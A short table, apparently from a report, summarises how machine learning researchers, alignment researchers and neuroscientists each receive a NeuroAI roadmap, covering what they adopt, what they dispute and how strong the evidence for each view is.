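| Machine learning researchers | Ideas and methods from neuroscience for inspecting models | Whether AI needs the brain to become more capable | The roadmap as a whole; the connectome proposal | Good for interpretability; weak for the rest, which relies on NeuroAI supporters' complaints and a shortage of replies |
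| Alignment researchers | Brain-like AGI as a small research agenda; sparse coding as a tool | Whether human social drives would make an AGI safe | Digital twins, the evolutionary curriculum and fine-tuning on brain data | Moderate for the agenda, from the 2025 review; weak for the roadmap, from an empty comment section and one acknowledgement |
| Neuroscientists | Safe robots, ethics training and brain maps | How much of AI's progress came from neuroscience | Alignment as a main reason for the research | Fairly good, from two large workshops, though one took place before the roadmap |
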